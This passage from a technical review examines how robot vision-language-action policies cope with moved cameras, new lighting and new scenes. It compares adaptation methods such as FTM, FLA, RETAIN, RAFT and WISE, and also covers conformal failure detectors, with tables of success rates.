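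Pan and colleagues nevertheless list Huang and colleagues' 87.2% beside their own 89.1%. Those figures can't show which method is better, because only Pan and colleagues' robot had an undisturbed second view. A fair comparison would use the same cameras for both methods. Tests that keep the wrist camera also provide little evidence about what happens if somebody knocks it out of position, which Li and colleagues leave for future work.

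### Cameras that keep moving

In principle, a slowly moving camera is a series of still cameras in different positions, so training on many positions should help. Tang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *The Moving Eye* (2026) by mounting the scene camera on a second robot arm. The first arm, which also had a wrist camera, put pens into a holder. A GR00T model trained with a fixed scene camera succeeded in 85% of attempts when that camera stayed still and 43% when it moved. Training on a mixture of moving and still cameras in varied positions raised these figures to 86% and 83%. The team calculated success rates for this task from 400 attempts.

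Tang and colleagues moved their camera at 5 cm per second and turned it at an average of about 11 degrees per second, keeping it within the region covered in training. A person carrying a camera can easily move it faster. The researchers treat very fast or abrupt camera movement as outside the scope of their method.

In a simulated test of 10,000 attempts by Bai and colleagues, the scene camera panned, circled, zoomed, jumped or shook. X-VLA succeeded in 34.4% of attempts overall and 21.3% of those with jumps. Adding Bai and colleagues' method, which predicts how the scene will change, raised X-VLA's overall score to 76.4%. Another model, InternVLA-A1.5, scored 93.5% overall and did just as well with jumps. But the wrist camera stayed in place throughout, so InternVLA-A1.5 may have succeeded by relying on it.

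There is even less evidence for hand-held cameras. Li and colleagues show CamVLA controlling a robot while a person moves the camera, but they give no success rate. CamVLA predicts each group of movements from an image and converts them using the camera orientation estimated from that same image, so the movements should remain valid if the camera turns afterwards. But the next image requires a new estimate, and CamVLA's estimates were off by more than 9 degrees even when the camera was stationary and only 15 degrees from a training position.

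## Adapting a robot to new conditions

CamVLA corrects for a moved camera and Cloak hides an unfamiliar gripper, but each handles only one kind of change. A robot in a new kitchen may face a new camera angle, new lighting and new objects at once. Some broader methods use a recording made in that kitchen, while others prepare the robot before anyone knows where it will work.

### Small corrections to the visual features

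Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tried to repair π0.5 by changing almost nothing. Their first method, feature token modulation (FTM), takes the list of features $F_j$ for each image patch and replaces it with

$$\hat F_j=(1+\gamma)\odot F_j+\beta$$

before the language model receives it. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The lists $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have 2,048 entries each and are the same for every patch, so training has only 4,096 numbers to learn. Suppose that one feature averages 2 under the old camera, but averages 5 and varies twice as much under the new one (invented figures). Setting both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to −0.5 for that feature restores the old average and the old spread.

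Feature linear adaptation (FLA) applies LoRA, the small two-table correction, only to the layers of the vision encoder, which adds 4.7 million trainable parameters. Both methods need one recorded demonstration of each task in the new condition. Training uses the ordinary loss on movements and leaves all the original weights frozen.

| Repair of π0.5 | Numbers to learn | Camera | Light | Background | Noise |
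|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| FTM | 4 thousand | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| FLA | 4.7 million | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| LoRA throughout the model | 467 million | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

When the camera was moved, FTM recovered most of the lost performance, and FLA did as well as LoRA applied throughout the model, a correction about 100 times as large. For the largest camera movements, FLA scored 87.9% and LoRA 85.6%. In all these tests, the robot also had a wrist camera.

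In the other three columns, FTM and FLA had almost nothing to correct. The results therefore support using them when the camera has moved, but give no reason to expect either method to help with a change such as a coloured spotlight. The tests also used the same tasks as the demonstrations. A correction learned while stacking blocks might not help the robot open a drawer, even with the camera in the same position.

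The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* describes a trial on a real Franka arm, with one demonstration from a new camera position for tasks such as stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. It reports consistent success but gives no success rates.

### Where the fault lies

Li and colleagues conclude that moving the camera distorts the visual features, while the parts of the model that handle reasoning and movement still work. Their results do show that the frozen parts can still produce the right movements from suitable features. Training 4,096 parameters was enough to recover most of the performance π0.5 had lost.

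That doesn't prove that the original features were wrong. Training adjusts the features until the frozen policy moves correctly, so it can also compensate for a fault in the policy. If the policy has learned to reach straight ahead for anything in the middle of the image, new features can make it respond to an object there as if the object were further to the right. w2VLA's failures with a moved camera, despite correct object locations, suggest that FTM and FLA work at least partly through this kind of compensation.

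The supplement offers a mathematical argument, but it is weak. It assumes from the start that all the lost performance comes from changes in the features. It then bounds how far the robot's behaviour can depart from the original:

$$\text{average change in behaviour}\;\le\;L\cdot\text{average of }\lVert\hat F-F^*\rVert$$

Here $F^*$ is the average of the features under the old camera and $L$ measures how sensitive the policy is to its input. Setting every entry of $\gamma$ to −1 and $\beta$ to $F^*$ makes the right-hand side zero, but every image would then produce the same features, and the policy couldn't tell one image from another. The bound therefore can't explain why a correction that preserves visual information works so well.

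### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

FTM and FLA need a demonstration from the new condition. But often the developer has only 50 or 100 demonstrations of a new task, all from one room, and wants the robot to do the task elsewhere. Training on these demonstrations can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the robot loses the general ability it would need there.

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, found a remedy that needs no extra training. Their method, RETAIN, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

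$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Simple averaging of weights failed completely when Aissi and colleagues mixed PaliGemma with π0-FAST. It probably works in RETAIN because both sets of weights already control a robot and differ only by a short period of fine-tuning, though Yadav and colleagues don't fully understand why it works.

A Franka arm learned to wipe a whiteboard and put plates in a rack, and was then tested with different objects, backgrounds and camera views. Policies with ordinary fine-tuning scored 70% to 80% in the familiar scene and 30% to 50% on average in the altered ones. In altered scenes, RETAIN scored over 60% on the plates and nearly 80% on the whiteboard. Each score comes from ten trials per scene and includes partial credit, so a robot that lined the plate up over the rack but never tried to insert it would get 60%. RETAIN's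 merged policy also did about as well as the original on 44 other tasks.

The developer has to choose $\alpha$. Yadav and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the real robot, picked the best value in one altered scene and used it in two others. RETAIN's advantage in altered scenes grew when they pretrained the original model on 76,000 recordings instead of 20,000, and grew again with Physical Intelligence's own data.

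In simulation, they varied $\alpha$ separately for the vision encoder, the language model and the action module. The best policy kept the fine-tuned vision encoder and action module and moved only the language model part of the way back toward its pretrained weights, with $\alpha=0.8$. This result can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' diagnosis that the fault is in vision, because FLA adapts a policy to a new view using a demonstration of it, whereas RETAIN limits the damage from demonstrations that lack variety. Changing the encoder can be the most efficient way to adapt to a new camera even if narrow fine-tuning does most of its harm in the language model, where Kachaev and colleagues also found most of the damage.

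### Learning to describe the scene first

*RAFT* (Grover, Kolobov and Shah, 2026) adds a step before fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro adds labels to the demonstration images, such as boxes around a mug and a bowl, the point to grasp, the gripper's path and a sentence about the plan. The robot model learns to produce these labels through LoRA corrections in its vision encoder and language model. *RAFT* then freezes the corrections and trains most of the remaining weights on the movements, so that errors in movement can't overwrite them.

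They compared several versions on a simulated pick-and-place task, with 106 attempts in each condition.

| Training | Familiar | New light | New textures | New object | Reworded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.6% | 87.7% | 92.5% | 35.8% | 91.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, vision encoder frozen | 91.5% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 40.6% | 91.5% | 79.6% |
| Labels and movements learned together | 79.2% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 17.9% | 75.5% | 63.2% |
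| RAFT | 95.3% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 43.4% | 91.5% | 83.2% |

RAFT's average is only 3.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, a difference that could be due to chance. The order of training mattered much more. Learning labels and movements together clearly hurt performance, and letting the corrections keep changing during the second stage lowered the average to 74.0%.

RAFT scored 44% on the drawer-opening task in the familiar scene and 28% with new textures, compared with 29% and 15% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its only labels for this task were boxes. Boxes gave no benefit with a new object in the pick-and-place task, so a developer can't assume that one type of label suits every task.

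After 50 demonstrations with a real Franka arm, RAFT succeeded in 75.0% of 68 attempts in altered conditions, while ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 27.9%.

| Condition | Ordinary fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 63% |
| New object colours | 33% | 83% |
| Extra objects | 25% | 75% |
| New tabletop | 25% | 65% |

A gap of 47 points over 68 attempts is too large to be due to chance. The team didn't vary the lighting or the wording on this robot, so the only evidence on those changes comes from simulation. RAFT did better in the altered scenes than in the familiar one, which suggests some of the altered scenes were easier.

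On a two-armed robot that had to open a box and put an object inside, RAFT completed 70% of attempts, ordinary fine-tuning 35% and RETAIN 29%. RETAIN may have been at a disadvantage because Grover and colleagues ran it with $\alpha=0.9$, which leaves the policy close to the fine-tuned one and is outside the range that Yadav and colleagues tried on their real robot.

RAFT seems to preserve some of the information that links words to objects. With RAFT, a probe trained on the later layers' activity was 51% to 53% accurate at identifying which of seven objects the robot was handling, compared with 45% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference is modest, and it can't show that the extra information caused the robot's success.

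### Practising on predicted video

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WISE*, improve a fine-tuned policy by letting it try out movements in predicted video. A small network picks out moments when the gripper is about to handle something. The policy proposes several movements, and a video model predicts what both cameras would record after each. A scoring model estimates how far each prediction advances the task. With $R_i$ for the score of movement $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the average and spread of the group's scores, the training signal is

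$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Movements with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. The predictions cover only a short period because errors in the video build up over time. Using them at selected moments worked better than using them throughout. In simulation, the success rate was 68.3% with about 28 selected moments and 60.4% with 138, and the selective version needed less than a quarter of the computing time.

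On a real robot, the team changed the height of the work surface, switched off a lamp, added distracting objects or reworded the instruction.

| Policy | Familiar conditions | Altered conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| π0 with WISE | 77.5% | 68.8% |
| π0.5 | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| π0.5 with WISE | 77.5% | 71.3% |

Most of the improvement also appears in familiar conditions, so WISE mainly made the robot better at the task. It also reduced the drop in performance caused by the changes, from 17.5 to 8.7 points for π0 and from 11.3 to 6.2 for π0.5. The paper averages results across the four changes, so they don't show how much WISE helped with the lamp or the wording.

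The training changed only the part of each policy that produces movements. The vision encoder and the language model stayed frozen, so the gains can't come from a better match between words and objects. Many of the original failures must have been movement errors that training could correct.

WISE needs a lot of computing power. Training the video model took about a week on 16 graphics processors, and each new task then took about ten hours on eight processors. The team also recorded 100 demonstrations for each real task.

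### Training in more places

Variety in training could make later repairs less necessary. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how a policy's score in new surroundings, $S$ (at most 1), depends on the number of training environments, $X$. The shortfall roughly followed a power law:

$$1-S=c\,X^{-k}$$

If $k$ were 0.5, quadrupling the number of environments would halve the shortfall. The number of training objects had a similar effect. When the environments and objects stayed the same, the number of demonstrations was not as clearly related to success. A developer with time for 100 demonstrations should therefore spread them over several kitchens and many cups.

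*π0.5* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, tested whether training in more locations helped mobile robots work in unfamiliar homes. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well on these tasks as a version that had also trained in the test homes. This result depended on including data from other robots, the web and other sources. Without that data, even a policy trained in the test homes did significantly worse.

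The researchers also separately measured how often the robot chose the object named in the instruction and how often it put the object in the right place. Both rates rose with more locations, and rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for unfamiliar ones.

Leaving out the web data (captions, questions and object locations) made no statistically significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Leaving out data from other robots worsened performance on both. Web data apparently helps the model connect new words with objects, while varied robot data also helps it carry out the task.

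Human video is another source of variety. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), average success on three real-robot tasks rose from 55% with robot data alone to 63.3%, 80% and 85% after pretraining on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours of video. The type of label mattered as much as the amount of video. Those runs used labels that a model learned from the changes between frames. With labels for people's hand movements, success reached 75% at 3,000 hours and fell back to 55% at 5,000. The experiment used the robot's usual tasks, so it measured skill rather than tolerance of new conditions.

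### Environments written by a language model

Putting robots in 104 homes is expensive, and generating environments with programs is much cheaper. *RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to write 5,000 simulated tasks as code. Each program builds a scene, provides the instruction and checks whether the robot has succeeded. Before accepting a program, the team tested whether its check accepted the finished task and rejected both the starting scene and deliberate near misses.

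RoMA is a robot policy built by training Qwen3.8, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, on solved examples of its tasks and then by trial and error. It writes out its calculations as it works. It picks the pixel that shows the object, calculates where the line from the camera through that pixel reaches the height of the table, and commands a movement in centimetres. Every prompt includes the camera's position and lens data, so if somebody moves the camera, the user can update those numbers without retraining the model.

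With equal training time, RoMA's success rate on LIBERO-PRO rose from 11.1% with 100 training environments to 56.1% with 5,000. The test used moved objects and changed tasks from three of the suites. On the changed tasks alone, RoMA averaged 55.1%, while π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO, had completed about 1% of such tasks in Zhou and colleagues' test. RoMA had never trained on LIBERO, so it had no memorised movements from the original tasks to repeat.

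However, the returns diminish. Using fifty times as many environments roughly halved the failure rate, from 88.9% to 43.9%. If the failure rate followed a power law through those two points, $k$ would be about 0.18, and halving the failure rate again would take around 250,000 environments.

Hu and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, although freezing it had ruined most policies that output motor commands directly. RoMA's first estimate of an object's horizontal position was still typically within 1.5 cm. The encoder's original features evidently contain enough detail to locate an object when the model calculates the geometry explicitly and can look again. RoMA's scores also stayed close to Qwen3.8's on seven tests of general ability, including questions about pictures and mathematics.

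On a real arm, RoMA succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts without training on any real-robot data. It takes almost five seconds to compute each reply, which contains up to four movements, so it can't catch a rolling ball. It also needs calibrated cameras.

The team tried dim light only once, with the images at about 20% of their usual brightness. RoMA still balanced a tennis ball on a can, but it needed 34 replies instead of 10. It located the ball and the can easily, but the ball hid the can's lid from the wrist camera, so RoMA spent most of the extra replies moving the arm to get another view of the lid.

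### Noticing trouble in time

Most VLAs don't check their work like this, so researchers have built separate detectors that could stop the robot or call a person. A detector computes a warning score at every moment and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many recent detectors set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only successful runs.

In a simplified version, let $s_i(t)$ be the score at time $t$ in successful run $i$, and let $m(t)$ be the average score at that time in a separate set of successful runs. For each of $n$ runs, compute the largest excess

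$$M_i=\max_t\big(s_i(t)-m(t)\big)$$

and sort these values from smallest to largest. To limit false alarms to a share $\delta$, take the value in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ and add it to $m(t)$. With 99 runs and $\delta=0.1$, this is the 90th value. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the other runs.

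FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's movements are also unusually uncertain. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes and sometimes hesitate in familiar ones. It also means missing more failures. If each signal independently caught 80% of failures, the two together would catch only 64%. FIPER limits false alarms but provides no bound on missed failures, because that would require examples of failure, which the method is designed to work without.

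A failure detector with a low false-alarm rate can still interrupt a robot often. *FailureSpot* (2026), which tries to identify when a failure begins, used 500 runs of π0, of which 407 (81.4%) succeeded. A 10% false-alarm rate would stop about 41 of those successful runs. If the detector also caught 80% of the 93 failures (an assumed figure), about a third of its alarms would be false.

The guarantee is also weakest when conditions change, which is when a robot most needs it. If the developer calibrates the detector at noon and the robot works at dusk, the scores may rise in every run, including the successful ones, and false alarms can far exceed 10%. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses changes in images and wording with a probe that reads the policy's internal activity, and uses contrasting examples in both training and calibration.

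*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a system that rewords instructions to help a robot and must recognise when rewording would do harm. The developers calibrate the system on altered scenes and instructions that they left out of training. The resulting limit on harmful rewording holds if new cases resemble the calibration cases, but nobody can guarantee that they will in a new setting, such as an unfamiliar kitchen.

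Some failures may give no warning. In LIBERO-Plus, for example, an arm given a new instruction can competently carry out its old task instead. The image is familiar and the arm's actions probably show little uncertainty, so a detector like FIPER could easily miss the error. To catch it, a detector has to compare the robot's target with the instruction.

### What each repair requires

The table compares success rates before and after each repair, including some that handle only one kind of change.

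| Repair | What it needs | In the new condition | In familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | One demonstration per task in the new condition | Moved camera: 49% to 91% | Original weights remain available |
| RETAIN | Weights from before fine-tuning, and a test scene for choosing $\alpha$ | Altered scenes: 30–50% to 60–80% | Similar |
| RAFT | Labels from a VLM and an extra training stage | Altered scenes: 28% to 75% | 60% to 63% |
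| WISE, with π0.5 | A video model and a lot of computing | Four changes: 50% to 71% | 61% to 78% |
| Altered colours with hue unchanged | Retraining on altered images | Coloured spotlight: 21% to 89% | 79% to 95% |
| Cloak | Retraining, and the new robot's geometry | Five-fingered hand: 17% to 63% | 77% to 75% |
| CamVLA | Training with several measured camera positions | Camera rotated 15°: 16% to 29% | 63% to 79% |
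| Event camera, compared with π0 | An extra sensor and retraining | Near-darkness: 15% to 53% | 75% to 73% |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the repairs, because they come from different robots, tasks and sizes of change. None of the repairs shows a large drop in performance in familiar conditions. However, FLA's correction fits only one camera position, so a robot whose camera moves back and forth between positions would have to switch the correction on and off.

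Combining adaptation methods doesn't always help. When Grover and colleagues applied RETAIN's averaging to a policy trained with RAFT, its success rate at opening a drawer fell slightly, from 38.1% to 36.2%.

The quality of the ordinary fine-tuning also affects how good a repair looks. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested π0.5 on one pick-and-place task with a low-cost arm. In familiar conditions, π0.5's success rate ranged from 4% to 65% depending on which weights were trained. That 61-point difference is larger than the gain from any repair in the table except the altered colours. A developer should therefore check whether the ordinary fine-tuning suits the task before adding a repair for new conditions.
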